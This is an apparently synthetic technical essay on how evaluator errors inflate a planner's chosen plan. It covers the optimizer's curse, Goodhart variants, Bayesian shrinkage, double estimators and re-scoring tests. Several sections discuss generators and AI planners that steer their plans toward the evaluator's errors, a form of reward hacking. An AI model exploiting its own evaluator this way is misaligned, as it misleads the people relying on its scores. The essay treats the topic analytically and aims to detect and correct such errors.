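# Optimizer's curse or adversarial exploitation: how a planner's evaluator errors reach the chosen plan

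## Planners, evaluators and the kinds of error that selection can reward

A planner is a person or system that estimates how good each of several courses of action would be and carries out the one with the best estimate. Examples include route-finding software, investment committees, and AI agents that draft several ways of doing a task before starting on one. The estimates contain errors, and the chosen plan often turns out worse than its estimate. Decision analysts call this post-decision disappointment. It can have quite different causes, and anyone building or judging a planner needs to know which one applies.

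Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, divide a decision into three phases: finding the feasible options, estimating what each is worth, and selecting the one with the highest estimate. A planner has a part for each phase:

- The generator proposes candidate plans.
- The evaluator (some authors call it a grader) gives each candidate a number.
- The ranking step compares the numbers and picks one candidate, normally the one with the highest number.

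For example, a homeowner who needs a new roof estimates that it will take 100 square metres of tiles and 20 metres of replacement timber. She writes these quantities on a form and sends it to several contractors, who fill in a price per unit. The contractors are the generator, because they produce the candidate plans. The evaluator is the form's calculation, which multiplies each price by its quantity and adds the results. The ranking step is her choice of the lowest total.

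Three quantities describe each candidate. The score S is the evaluator's output. The true value V is what the plan is really worth by the goal of whoever set up the planner (the designer, here the homeowner). The error E is the difference between them, so that

S = V + E.

This holds by definition, because E includes every difference between the score and the true value, whether it comes from random noise, consistent optimism, considerations the evaluator leaves out, or deliberate distortion. In the roof example, a lower price is better, so the score is minus the total on the form and the true value is minus the final bill, assuming all the contractors do equally good work. The ranking step compares only S, so a candidate can win because its V is high or because its E is high.

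### Lucky errors and steered ones

Suppose the rot goes further than the homeowner thought, and the job needs 40 metres of timber instead of 20. Contractor A asks £60 per square metre of tiles and £50 per metre of timber. His total on the form is £7,000 and his final bill is £8,000, so the form overrates his bid by £1,000.

Contractor B means to charge the same prices but copies the tile price, £57, from an old catalogue. His total is £6,700. He later spots the slip, the homeowner agrees to pay the current price, and the bill comes to £8,000. If A and B are the only bidders, B wins because of his accidental error.

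Contractor C has looked in the loft and guesses that the timber figure is too low. He asks £50 for tiles and £90 for timber. His bid totals £6,800 and his final bill is £8,600. If A were the only other bidder, C would win by £200 and then cost the homeowner £600 more than A would have.

Whether B or C wins, the homeowner sees much the same thing, a winning quote followed by a bill well above it. Real contractors do use C's trick. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö cite evidence that contractors who bid by unit price raise their prices on items whose quantities they expect to overrun and lower them on items whose quantities they expect to fall short. This increases their expected profit without increasing the bid.

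B's win is a case of the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this name to the expected overrating of an option chosen for having the highest of several noisy estimates, even if each estimate is right on average. The expected size of the overrating follows from the number of candidates and the spread of the errors, and a Bayesian adjustment removes it if the assumptions about that spread are sound. C's win is adversarial exploitation, because he shaped his bid to fit a mistake in the evaluator. There may be no comparable formula for how much better C can make his bid look than it is, which depends on what he knows about the form and how much freedom it leaves him. If the homeowner had learned from honest bids to add, say, 15 per cent, that correction would be too small for C's bid, and if C heard about it he could adjust his bid to get around it.

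To explain a disappointing plan, we need to know whether the planner selected a candidate that the evaluator had overrated by chance, or whether something had steered the candidates towards the evaluator's errors before selection.

### The same question about roads and railways

Transport economists have argued over this. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) reports that cost overruns of 50 per cent are common in large projects and overruns above 100 per cent are not rare. Flyvbjerg has argued in a series of papers that honest mistakes cannot account for this record, since they would scatter around zero, and that project promoters must be misrepresenting their figures.

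*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) showed that the argument is invalid. In its model, forecasts are unbiased across the whole pool of proposals, and a project goes ahead if its forecast payoff, combined with other random influences on the decision, clears a threshold. The average forecast error among approved projects is then positive, because for any given true payoff, a project is more likely to clear the threshold if its forecast is too high. Nobody learns how the rejected projects would have turned out, so the errors in the other direction go unseen. Raising the threshold increases the average error among approved projects.

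Eliasson and Fosgerau then checked whether the effect could be big enough to matter. They took the 461 investments that competed for a place in the Swedish transport plan for 2010–2021, treated the official costs and benefits as the truth, and added random errors. A simulated planner then selected the 100 projects with the highest apparent ratio of benefit to cost. Errors with a standard deviation of 30 per cent produced average cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of about 15 per cent, and a standard deviation of 50 per cent produced about 30 per cent. Average overruns in a survey of 21 real studies ranged from 0 to 50 per cent. Because the noise levels are assumed, the simulation shows that selection could produce overruns of the usual size, but not that it did. Eliasson and Fosgerau say that they can refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and that there is substantial evidence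 of deliberate deception.

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö tried to measure how much of a cost overrun comes from systematic bias and how much from selection. Their data cover 5,610 highway contracts that California's transport department awarded between 2000 and 2014, nearly always to one of the two lowest bidders. The winning bids totalled $24.88 billion and the final payments $27.65 billion, an overrun of $2.77 billion. In 131 cases there was only one bid and so nothing to select from, which means any average gap between bid and payment must be a bias in the bids themselves. Applying that estimate to the other contracts, they attributed 24 per cent of the overrun to systematic bias and 67 per cent to selection, and left 9 per cent unexplained. The intervals are wide, at 0 to 45 per cent for systematic bias and 49 to 82 per cent for selection.

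The 67 per cent can include the effects of dishonest pricing, because "systematic bias" in their model is an average over all bids. If one contractor in six prices like C and the other five are honest, the average hardly moves, but the contractor who skews his prices wins far more than a sixth of the contracts, and the model attributes most of the resulting overrun to selection. The 67 per cent measures how much of the disappointment arises when someone compares the bids, not why the bids contained errors.

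### Four ways for a measure to fail

The most widely used vocabulary for these failures comes from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control, and people now apply his name to almost any case where pursuing a target goes wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four effects. In their set-up, a "regulator" has a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and keeps the states of the world where M is above a cutoff. For a planner, G is the true value V, M is the score S, and the regulator is whoever chooses by the score.

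Regressional Goodhart is the effect of plain noise. The model is

M = G + normal(μ, σ²),

and a state with a very high M probably has a high G and also a high noise term. Selecting on the metric therefore selects for noise as well, and G will on average fall short of M. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects, since no inexact metric escapes it. The optimizer's curse belongs here.

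Regressional error often does little harm to the choice itself. If value and score follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, the candidate with the highest score still has the highest expected value, and the designer's only mistake is to expect too much of it. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment and mathematics, credits this observation to Garrabrant. But the article also gives an example in which unbiased noise usually leads to a bad choice. Five actions are worth $10 each, and the evaluator's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are worth minus $20 each, with a standard deviation of $100. With these figures, the highest estimate belongs to one of the bad actions about nine times in ten. This happens even though nobody has an interest in the outcome, because the evaluator is much less reliable about the bad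 actions and the ranking step ignores the difference.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two routes. One is an insufficient model, where the designer has learned a simplified relationship that is accurate enough for ordinary cases. Suppose a plan's true value is 10x − x² for some feature x, and the designer has only seen plans with x between 0 and 1. The best straight-line fit to that range is roughly 9x + 0.17, which is never off by more than 0.17 within that range. If the generator offers plans with x up to 12, the plan with x = 12 gets the top score, about 108, but its true value is −24. The best available plan has x = 5 and is worth 25.

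The other route is a change of regime, which they write as

G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a.

In this case, the relationship between score and value changes past the boundary a, no matter how well the designer learned it below a. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand. With a = 10, x = 0 and y = −8, a plan that scores 10 is worth 10 and a plan that scores 11 is worth 3.

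The kind of average correction that works for noise is not much use against extremal error, because the designer would have to estimate the correction from ordinary cases, where the error is small.

Causal Goodhart occurs only when the regulator intervenes in the world rather than just selecting. If a teacher drills pupils in general test-taking skill, which affects scores on two different tests, the correlation between those scores will probably drop. If the teacher rewrites the grades, the grades stop measuring learning altogether. The regulator can break the original relationship even while understanding it perfectly. For example, someone might use good wind data to place windmills but build so many that they change the wind.

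### A category defined by who is pushing

Adversarial Goodhart, the fourth effect, is where "an agent with different goals than the regulator causes the collapse." This definition specifies who causes the collapse, while those of the regressional, extremal and causal effects describe what happens between the metric and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant reflect this difference when they explain that the second agent may do its damage by creating an extremal effect, by worsening the regressional effect that is always there, or by a causal intervention.

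Their simplest adversarial model takes its name from Campbell's law, the observation that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. The regulator (R) and the agent (A) each have a goal and a metric:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

X is the error in the regulator's metric, and the agent picks its own metric after seeing the regulator's. Suppose X is normal noise around zero. Across all states, a high M_A then carries no information about G_A on average, because X is as likely to be negative as positive. The regulator then keeps only the states with high M_R, and X is positive in most of those, so within that set a high M_A does go with a high G_A. The agent has chosen its metric so that the regulator's own selection produces this correlation. In the roofing example, X is the amount by which the form overrates a bid, and G_A is the contractor's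 profit. A contractor who submits only bids in which both are large can let the homeowner choose among them.

Then there are the cases where the regulator supplies the motive. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cobra effects, after a story (possibly untrue) about colonial India, in which the authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. The regulator adds its metric to the agent's original goal:

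new G_A = old G_A + M_R.

In the normal cobra effect, the agent tampers with a cause that the regulator overlooked, such as the supply of snakes. In the non-causal cobra effect, the agent searches for states in which the metric is high, as it is rewarded for doing, without tampering with anything. That search alone produces extremal effects or makes regressional ones worse.

The non-causal case is the important one for planners. A generator trained to produce high-scoring plans is an agent with the regulator's metric as its goal, even if it has no hostility to the designer and no purpose of its own. This case is adversarial if we classify it by who is optimizing the metric, but its mechanism is extremal or regressional. It is therefore not useful to ask whether a planner's error is regressional or adversarial, because it can be both. It can also be neither, as when a fixed generator happens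 to produce an x of 12 for an evaluator trained on values below 1.

Arbital's account does not need a second agent. "Goodhart's Curse", a term coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the claim that a powerful optimizer which neutrally maximises a proxy will in effect seek out the places where the proxy exceeds the true value. The article compares the optimizer to a genie that finds the loophole in a wish without meaning to cheat, because very high values of the proxy are disproportionately found at loopholes. The optimizer does not need an explicit list of candidates either. A program that improves one plan by small steps, each in the direction that raises the score, also follows the evaluator's upward errors. The article concedes that nobody has yet written out convincing conditions for when the curse applies, and the joint normal case shows that it is not always harmful.

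### The shape of the errors and the aim of the generator

It helps to replace the one question with two. What shape do the errors have? And is the generator aimed at them?

The shape of the errors covers how large they get, how common the very large ones are, and whether they grow in unfamiliar situations. It matters even when nothing is deliberately exploiting the errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results in which the outcome of strong selection depends on the tails, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. If true values have a heavier tail than the errors, selecting harder on the score keeps raising the true value. As the errors' tail becomes relatively heavier, the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers falls to zero, and further selection stops helping. In the worst case, that correlation turns negative and selecting harder lowers the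 true value.

Aim is about where the candidates come from. A generator can propose plans without any regard to their scores. It can also pursue high scores. Since S = V + E, such a generator gains as much from a pound of error as from a pound of value, and will tend to supply whichever is cheaper to produce. Or it can pursue the errors themselves, as contractor C does, because its own goal depends on getting a bad plan through. The roofing trade has examples of every combination:

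| Aim of the generator | Errors that look like ordinary noise | Errors that grow in unusual plans |
|---|---|---|
| None | A contractor copies a price from an old catalogue | A contractor offers a new material with upkeep costs that the form has no line for |
| High scores | A firm tries several price lists and keeps the one that wins most work, which is the one with the most omissions | A firm keeps thinning its tiles because lower quotes win, until the roofs leak |
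| The errors themselves | A contractor spots a wrong quantity and shifts his prices to suit | A contractor designs a product around costs that the form leaves out |

The homeowner can learn about shape by comparing quotes with final bills, if she has some bills for the kinds of roof she did not choose. She has to look at how the contractors arrive at their quotes to learn about aim. A planner that generates and ranks its own plans is harder to place in the table. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that some designs of this sort give the planner an incentive to exploit its own evaluator's errors. The top left cell is the easiest to deal with because the overrating can be calculated in advance.

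## Calculating and correcting the bias from picking the highest score

When the errors are random noise, the highest score overstates the candidate's true value by an average amount that depends on the number of candidates, how noisy their scores are, how much of that noise they share, and how far apart their true values are.

### Why unbiased scores still disappoint

Smith and Winkler have a short proof that the winner's score is too high on average. Assume that every score is unbiased, so that a plan's error averages zero whatever the plan is worth. Let c be the plan with the highest score (the chosen one) and b the plan with the highest true value (the best one). They may be the same plan. Then

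S_c − V_c ≥ S_c − V_b ≥ S_b − V_b.

The first step holds because no plan is worth more than b, and the second because no plan scores higher than c. The right-hand side is the error of plan b, which averages zero because noise has no influence on which plan is truly best. The left-hand side is the error of the chosen plan, which is never smaller, so its average is at least zero. As *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out, that average is exactly zero only if the scores are certain to pick the best plan. The proof does not assume normal distributions, equal noise or independent errors.

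Suppose three plans are all worth zero, and the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. The highest score falls below zero only if all three scores do, which happens one time in eight. More generally, if each score falls below x with probability F(x), the highest of n independent scores falls below x with probability F(x)ⁿ, as Ben-Haim (2019) derives in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. In this example, the highest score averages 0.85, which Smith and Winkler call the expected disappointment.

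The bias is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. If three contractors would all end up charging the same, and each quote has a random error with a standard deviation of £500, the homeowner should expect the final bill to exceed the lowest quote by about £425.

The expected disappointment grows with the number of candidate plans, but each added plan increases it by less. It is 0.56 standard deviations with two equally good plans, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

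Equal plans are the worst case for disappointment, since nothing but noise separates them. Smith and Winkler also looked at three plans worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, with unit noise as before. The figures in their 2006 paper were wrong because of a mistake in the simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, gave new ones:

| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best plan |
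|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The figure in the original paper for a separation of 1 was 0.22. The old numbers are still in circulation, for example in Ben-Haim's notes. The error seems to come from subtracting the value of the best plan from the winning score, which reproduces the old numbers. Disappointment is the winning score minus the value of the chosen plan, which is sometimes worse than the best one.

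The bias is smaller when the candidates' errors are correlated. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the winner is then overrated. If the errors always go the same way, the winner is as likely to be underrated as overrated, and the average disappointment is zero. For normal errors with the same correlation ρ between every pair, the expected disappointment is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. This is because the shared part of the error cannot affect which plan wins.

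This matters for planners that apply one evaluator to every option. Suppose the homeowner's form leaves out £500 of scaffolding that every contractor will charge for. Her final bill will be £500 higher than she expects, but the omission doesn't favour any contractor. It is an ordinary bias that she can learn to correct by adding £500.

### When the plans differ in value

A generator usually produces plans of varying quality. Suppose their true values and the evaluator's errors are independent and standard normal. The scores then have a variance of 2, and the expected winning score among n plans is √2 times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Value and error contribute equally to this variance, so on average half of any score is true value and half is error.

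| Candidates | Expected score of the winner | Expected true value | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

Going from ten candidates to a million roughly triples both the overrating and the true value of the chosen plan, so a designer who searches more widely gets a better plan despite overrating it more. Both quantities grow slowly because the highest of n normal draws rises no faster than √(2 ln n). These results depend on the errors having normal tails. With heavy-tailed errors, more search can stop improving the chosen plan.

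Noise also makes the chosen plan worse, and a better forecast of that plan's value cannot fix this. When the designer picks from 1,000 plans using these noisy scores, the chosen plan is worth 2.29 on average, compared with 3.24 if the scores were perfect.

### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as a noisy measurement and combine it with what the designer knew beforehand. That prior knowledge takes the form of a distribution of true values across the kind of plans the generator produces. Suppose it is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the evaluator's noise is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a true value v, given a score s, is proportional to

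exp(−(v − m)² / 2τ²) × exp(−(s − v)² / 2σ²).

The first factor measures how common plans worth v are, and the second how common errors of size s − v are. Their product is another normal curve in v, so its mean lies at its peak, where

(v − m)/τ² = (s − v)/σ².

Solving for v gives the corrected score, also called the posterior mean:

corrected score = m + k(s − m), where k = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The factor k is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between plans. It is close to 1 when the noise is negligible, so the score needs little correction, and close to 0 when noise accounts for nearly all the variance, so the designer should expect an average plan whatever the score. In the example with standard normal values and errors, m is 0 and k is one half, so a winner that scores 4.58 gets a corrected score of 2.29, which matches its expected true value.

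One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that correcting the estimates only produces new estimates, and asked why picking the highest of those wouldn't lead to disappointment too.

The raw and corrected scores are unbiased in different senses. The raw scores are unbiased given the true values, so plans that are truly worth 2 have raw scores that average 2. The corrected scores are unbiased given the raw scores. In the standard normal example, plans with a raw score of 2 have true values that average 1, which is their corrected score. Smith and Winkler describe this as a matter of proper conditioning. The planner knows the scores but not the true values when it decides, so its estimates should be right on average given the scores.

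That is also why a correct posterior mean needs no further adjustment for the fact that the plan won. The ranking step works only from the scores. Anyone who has all the scores can already see which plan won, so the winning adds no information about its value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* puts this in one line. Write V̂_c for the corrected score of the chosen plan and E[ ] for an average. Then

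E[V_c − V̂_c] = E[ E[V_c | all scores] − V̂_c ] = 0,

because V̂_c is by definition the average of V_c given the scores. It makes no difference whether c was the best of three or the best of a million.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* argues that the correction also leads to choices at least as good on average as those made without it, a point Smith and Winkler did not make explicitly. For any set of scores, the plan with the highest posterior mean is by definition the plan with the highest expected value, so no other rule that uses the same scores can do better on average.

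Selection does sometimes need its own adjustment. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, contrast two cases from online product testing. A company that tests many different changes and launches those that pass a threshold can rely on the posterior mean to estimate their effects. If it instead tests one change many times and keeps only the tests that passed, it can't rely on the posterior mean, because it has discarded the results that would have corrected the estimate. A planner can make the same mistake if it scores each plan twenty times with a noisy evaluator, records only each plan's highest score and treats that score as a single measurement.

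### Equal noise and unequal noise

If every plan has the same prior and the same noise, the correction moves all the scores towards m by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. The planner still picks the same plan, but the forecast of its value improves, which is useful for setting a budget or deciding whether to act.

When noise differs between plans, so does k, and the correction can change their order. In Arbital's example of five good actions (worth 10, noise 2) and five bad ones (worth −20, noise 100), ranking by raw score usually picks a bad action, because the highest of the five bad scores averages about 96.

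Suppose the designer knows the noise levels and uses a prior with a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15, which are the actual mean and spread of the ten true values. Then k = 225/(225 + 4) = 0.98 for the good actions and k = 225/(225 + 10,000) = 0.022 for the bad ones. The correction lowers a good action's score of 10 to 9.7 and a bad action's score of 96 to about −2.8. A bad action would need a raw score of about 665 to match that good action, which is nearly seven standard deviations above its true value. The planner now picks a good action practically every time.

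The designer needed to know only which scores were unreliable, not which actions were bad. An evaluator that also estimates the uncertainty of each score therefore helps a planner a lot, as long as those estimates are roughly accurate.

### If the prior or the noise level is wrong

The proof that corrected scores do not disappoint assumes that the designer's prior matches the distribution the plans really come from. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* uses this assumption to resolve an apparent paradox. With a very wide prior, k is nearly 1 and the corrected scores are almost the same as the raw ones, yet only the corrected scores are supposed to be free of the curse. If true values really are that spread out, the plans are so far apart that noise hardly ever changes the winner, and there is little curse to remove. If the designer wrongly believes they are that spread out, the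 curse remains at nearly full strength. The essay expects this to be the usual mistake, because people who know little about their options tend to choose priors that are too wide.

In the standard normal example, if the designer thinks that true values have a standard deviation of 2 when it is really 1, k comes out as 0.8 instead of 0.5. The winner's corrected score is then too high by 0.3 times its raw score. This excess averages 0.65 for the best of 10, 1.38 for the best of 1,000 and 2.06 for the best of a million. It grows as the search widens, as did the error from the original noise.

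Misjudging the noise can also make the planner choose badly. If the designer in the Arbital example believes the noise on the bad actions is 20 when it is really 100, k for those actions becomes 0.36. A bad action that scores 96 then has a corrected score of about 31, well above that of any good action, and the planner goes back to picking a bad action almost four times in five.

In practice the noise levels are estimates too, and some will be too low by chance. A planner that picks the highest corrected score favours plans whose noise the designer has underestimated, because the correction shrinks their scores too little. A set of a million candidates probably includes some serious underestimates, while a set of ten may not.

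Past plans with known outcomes are the best source for the prior, provided the generator has not changed since. Without them, a designer can estimate the prior from the candidates themselves. Scoring some plans repeatedly gives an estimate of σ², and since the variance of scores across plans is τ² + σ², subtracting that estimate leaves τ². This works only if the errors change from one scoring to the next. An error that recurs each time a plan is scored looks like a real difference between plans, so σ² comes out too low and τ² too high, and both mistakes push k towards 1. For the prior's mean, Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior, which treats that mean as uncertain. The scores then shrink towards a weighted average of the designer's initial guess and the mean of all the scores.

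### Shrinkage that relies less on the prior

Meta runs large numbers of product experiments and launches the changes that appear to work, which exposes it to the same curse. Mudd and colleagues, who work there, proposed a form of shrinkage that is more forgiving of a wrong prior. Ordinary shrinkage uses one prior variance τ² for every experiment. Their hybrid method widens the prior for experiments with extreme results. With a prior mean of zero, it replaces τ² by (s² + τ²)/4, where s is the experiment's own estimate. The amount it subtracts from a positive estimate is then

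4σ²s / (s² + τ² + 4σ²).

As s becomes very large, this falls towards zero. Ordinary shrinkage subtracts a fixed proportion of s, however large s is.

In simulations, ordinary shrinkage removed the bias entirely when the prior was right, and no other method did better. As the true average effect moved away from the assumed zero, ordinary shrinkage got worse and the hybrid degraded less. When true effects had much heavier tails than the prior, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction, because it shrank the estimates for real successes along with those for lucky ones. The hybrid still improved on the raw estimates.

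Another simulation covered hidden selection, in which someone launches a change because it did well on two measures but analyses only one. If the true effects on the two measures are correlated, success on the other measure is evidence of a real effect, and an analysis that ignores it shrinks the estimate too far. The hybrid had less bias than ordinary shrinkage in this simulation but a larger mean squared error.

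Mudd and colleagues also tested the methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples, comparing each estimate with the result of the repeat. The average absolute error, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the raw estimates, 1.121 for ordinary shrinkage (12 per cent lower) and 1.012 for the hybrid (21 per cent lower). The repeats also contain noise, which no correction can remove, so the improvement in estimating the true effects was probably larger. However, selection may not have done much harm in these experiments. In a shorter version of the work, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the 90 per cent confidence intervals around the raw estimates had 92 per cent coverage, and a severe winner's curse would have pushed that figure well below 90.

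Whether the hybrid suits a planner depends on what usually causes an extreme score. The method assumes that a very large estimate probably reflects a very large effect. That assumption is false in the standard normal example, where a plan that scores 6.88 (the average for the best of a million) is worth 3.44 on average. Ordinary shrinkage corrects the score to 3.44, while the hybrid corrects it only to 6.35. The harder a planner searches, the more its winner resembles the extreme results that the hybrid barely corrects. The method protects real outliers from overcorrection, but it is a poor safeguard for a designer who is more worried about outlying errors.

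### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

Another remedy needs no prior. The planner gets two independent scores, A and B, for every plan. It chooses the plan with the highest A score and uses that plan's B score as the forecast. An error that raises a plan's A score doesn't affect its B score, so the B score is unbiased for whichever plan wins.

Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, called this the double estimator and proved that it is biased downward as an estimate of the best plan's value. The B score is right on average about the chosen plan, but the chosen plan is sometimes not the best, so the score is on average at or below the value of the best plan. This doesn't matter when deciding whether to go ahead with the chosen plan, but it can matter when estimating how good a set of options is.

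Using a second score to value the winner can make the chosen plan worse, depending on how the planner gets that score. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* discusses the case where the designer has to split a fixed amount of information, so whatever goes into valuing the winner is not available for choosing it. In the standard normal example, suppose the noise variance of 1 comes from pooling two measurements, each with variance 2. A planner that pools them and picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans gets a plan worth 2.29 on average. If it chooses with one measurement and values the winner with the other, its forecast is unbiased, but the plan is worth only 1.87 on average.

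A planner can often avoid this trade-off by using all its information to choose a plan and then evaluating that plan once more. This adds one evaluation to the thousand it has already made.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* applies the same reasoning to machine learning, where developers set aside test data to measure how well a trained model works. If they try several models and keep the one that does best on the test data, its test score is too high again because they used that score to choose it. The same would happen if a planner re-scored its top plan, got a low score, and moved on to the runner-up, continuing until a plan's new score was high enough. That score would also need an independent check.

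### How the bias builds up over several steps

So far the planner has made one comparison. Many planners look several steps ahead, and each step has a comparison of its own.

Averaging over many comparisons does not remove the bias. *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees* (Gelman, Rogard and Lu, 2007), which Gelman revisited in 2026, studies a problem in which chance first determines which of many situations the decision-maker is in, and she then picks the better-looking of two options. Suppose she values the whole tree by taking the higher estimate in each situation and averaging the results. If the two options are always equally good and the noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of one, each situation contributes an average overestimate of 0.56, and averaging over a hundred situations leaves it at 0.56. The paper offers two corrections. One is hierarchical Bayesian inference,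 which is the kind of shrinkage described above. The other is the parametric bootstrap, which simulates fresh data from a fitted model, repeats the whole calculation on it, and uses the bias in the simulations to correct the real estimate.

In a sequence of decisions the bias can also accumulate. Q-learning is a standard method for learning, by trial and error, how much total future reward each action leads to. After an action brings a reward r and leads to a new situation, the method moves its estimate for that action towards

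r + γ × (the highest estimate among the actions available next),

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, so the target is too high, and so is the new estimate. As *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) explains, the inflated estimate then feeds into the updates of the situations that came before.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this overestimation as a prime source of failure when people combined such methods with approximate value estimates. If the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, and there are m actions to choose from, a single update is too high by up to

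γε(m − 1)/(m + 1).

The maximum applies when all the actions are equally good. With ten such actions, individual errors no larger than ε = 1, and γ = 0.95, the maximum is 0.78. If each step adds a new overestimate of this size, an estimate that looks ten steps ahead is too high by about 6.2, and the excess approaches 15.5 as the number of steps grows.

Van Hasselt used roulette to show how the bias builds up. His learner could choose between 170 bets of $1, nearly all with an expected loss of about 5 cents, or stop playing, which paid $0. After every bet, it faced the same choice again. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, one version of Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster. It keeps two sets of estimates learned from separate experience and uses one set to value the action that looks best in the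 other.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed that this bias can arise even without random outcomes like those in roulette. They considered actions that are all equally good, with estimates whose errors cancel out across the actions but are not all zero. If C is the mean squared error and m the number of actions, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). This holds whatever the source of the errors, and they need not be independent. In one illustration with no randomness, they fitted ten curves to exact values of the same function, using different sample points for each curve. At almost every point, the highest of the ten curves was above the true function.

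The same thing happened at scale in DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network and had reached human-level scores on many Atari games. Although the games were deterministic, DQN overestimated the value of its own play, in some games enormously. In two of the extreme cases, the agent's scores fell when the overestimates rose sharply. Van Hasselt and colleagues then changed DQN so that its current network chose the action and an older copy of the network estimated that action's value. Although the older copy does not provide an independent estimate, the change made the values more accurate and led to much higher scores in several games. This is evidence that the overestimation had harmed decisions as well as forecasts. Overestimating every action equally would not have affected decisions, because the actions' ranking would have stayed the same.

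### A test for the optimizer's curse

The double estimator can also help diagnose a score that seems too high. The designer can score the planner's chosen plan again with independent noise and see how much the score drops.

1. Record the winner's original score.
2. Score the same plan again, without changing it and without letting the result affect the choice.
3. Repeat this over many decisions and calculate the average drop.
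4. Compare the average drop with the one that the noise model predicts, and compare the new scores with real outcomes where there are any.

In the standard normal example with 1,000 candidates, the chosen plan's original score averages 4.58. If all the error is noise that is redrawn each time a plan is scored, its second score averages 2.29, the same as its true value. In that case, the optimizer's curse explains all of the excess in the original score.

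Now suppose that half of the error variance comes from something that recurs whenever the evaluator scores the same plan, such as a cost that it leaves out. The original winning score still averages 4.58 and the true value 2.29, but the second score averages 3.44, because re-scoring removes only the random half of the excess. A single decision isn't enough to distinguish this case from entirely random error, because the drop varies too much between decisions. Over 25 decisions, the average drop has a standard error of about 0.25, which is small enough to tell a drop of 2.29 from one of 1.15.

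The way to get fresh noise depends on the evaluator. If the score comes from a simulation with random inputs, the designer can rerun it with new inputs. If the evaluator is a fixed formula or a trained network that always gives the same plan the same score, running it again will show no drop, however large the error. The designer then needs a second evaluator built from different data. When van Hasselt and colleagues valued the highest of their ten curves with a second curve fitted to different points, most of the overestimate disappeared, even though each curve was perfectly repeatable.

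An excess that remains after re-scoring needs another explanation. The two evaluators may make the same error because they learned from similar data. The search may have found a plan that triggers this error by accident, or something may have steered the plan toward it. Re-scoring cannot distinguish between these two cases. Shrinkage will not protect against a planted error either, because the size of that error does not follow the noise distribution used to set k.

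## Checking whether more search still improves the chosen plan

Re-scoring a plan with a second evaluator cannot reveal an error that both evaluators share. The designer can look for such errors by varying how many candidates the planner compares and checking whether the chosen plan's true value rises with its score. A rising score does not show that the plan is better, because adding candidates never lowers the maximum score.

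If the evaluator's errors are independent normal noise, more search still improves the chosen plan. In the standard normal example, the plan chosen from 1,000 was worth about twice as much as the plan chosen from ten. If the chosen plan's true value levels off or falls as search increases, the simple optimizer's curse no longer describes the errors. This can happen even when nobody has attacked the evaluator.

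### Drawing the curve

The designer can get the whole curve from one pool of N candidates by scoring them all, finding their true values and sorting them by score. If the planner had seen only n of these plans, picked at random, the plan in position i (counting up from the lowest score) would have won with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator counts the sets in which all the other plans rank below plan i.

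Suppose four plans, from lowest to highest score, have true values of 1, 3, 6 and 2. A plan picked at random is worth 3 on average. Picking the best-scored of two random plans raises the average to 3.5, but it falls to 3 with three plans and 2 with all four. It falls because the evaluator overrates the top plan, and a wider search is more likely to include it.

A single pool gives only a rough curve because the point at n = N depends on one plan, so the designer should average over many tasks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculated its best-of-n curves from shared pools in this way.

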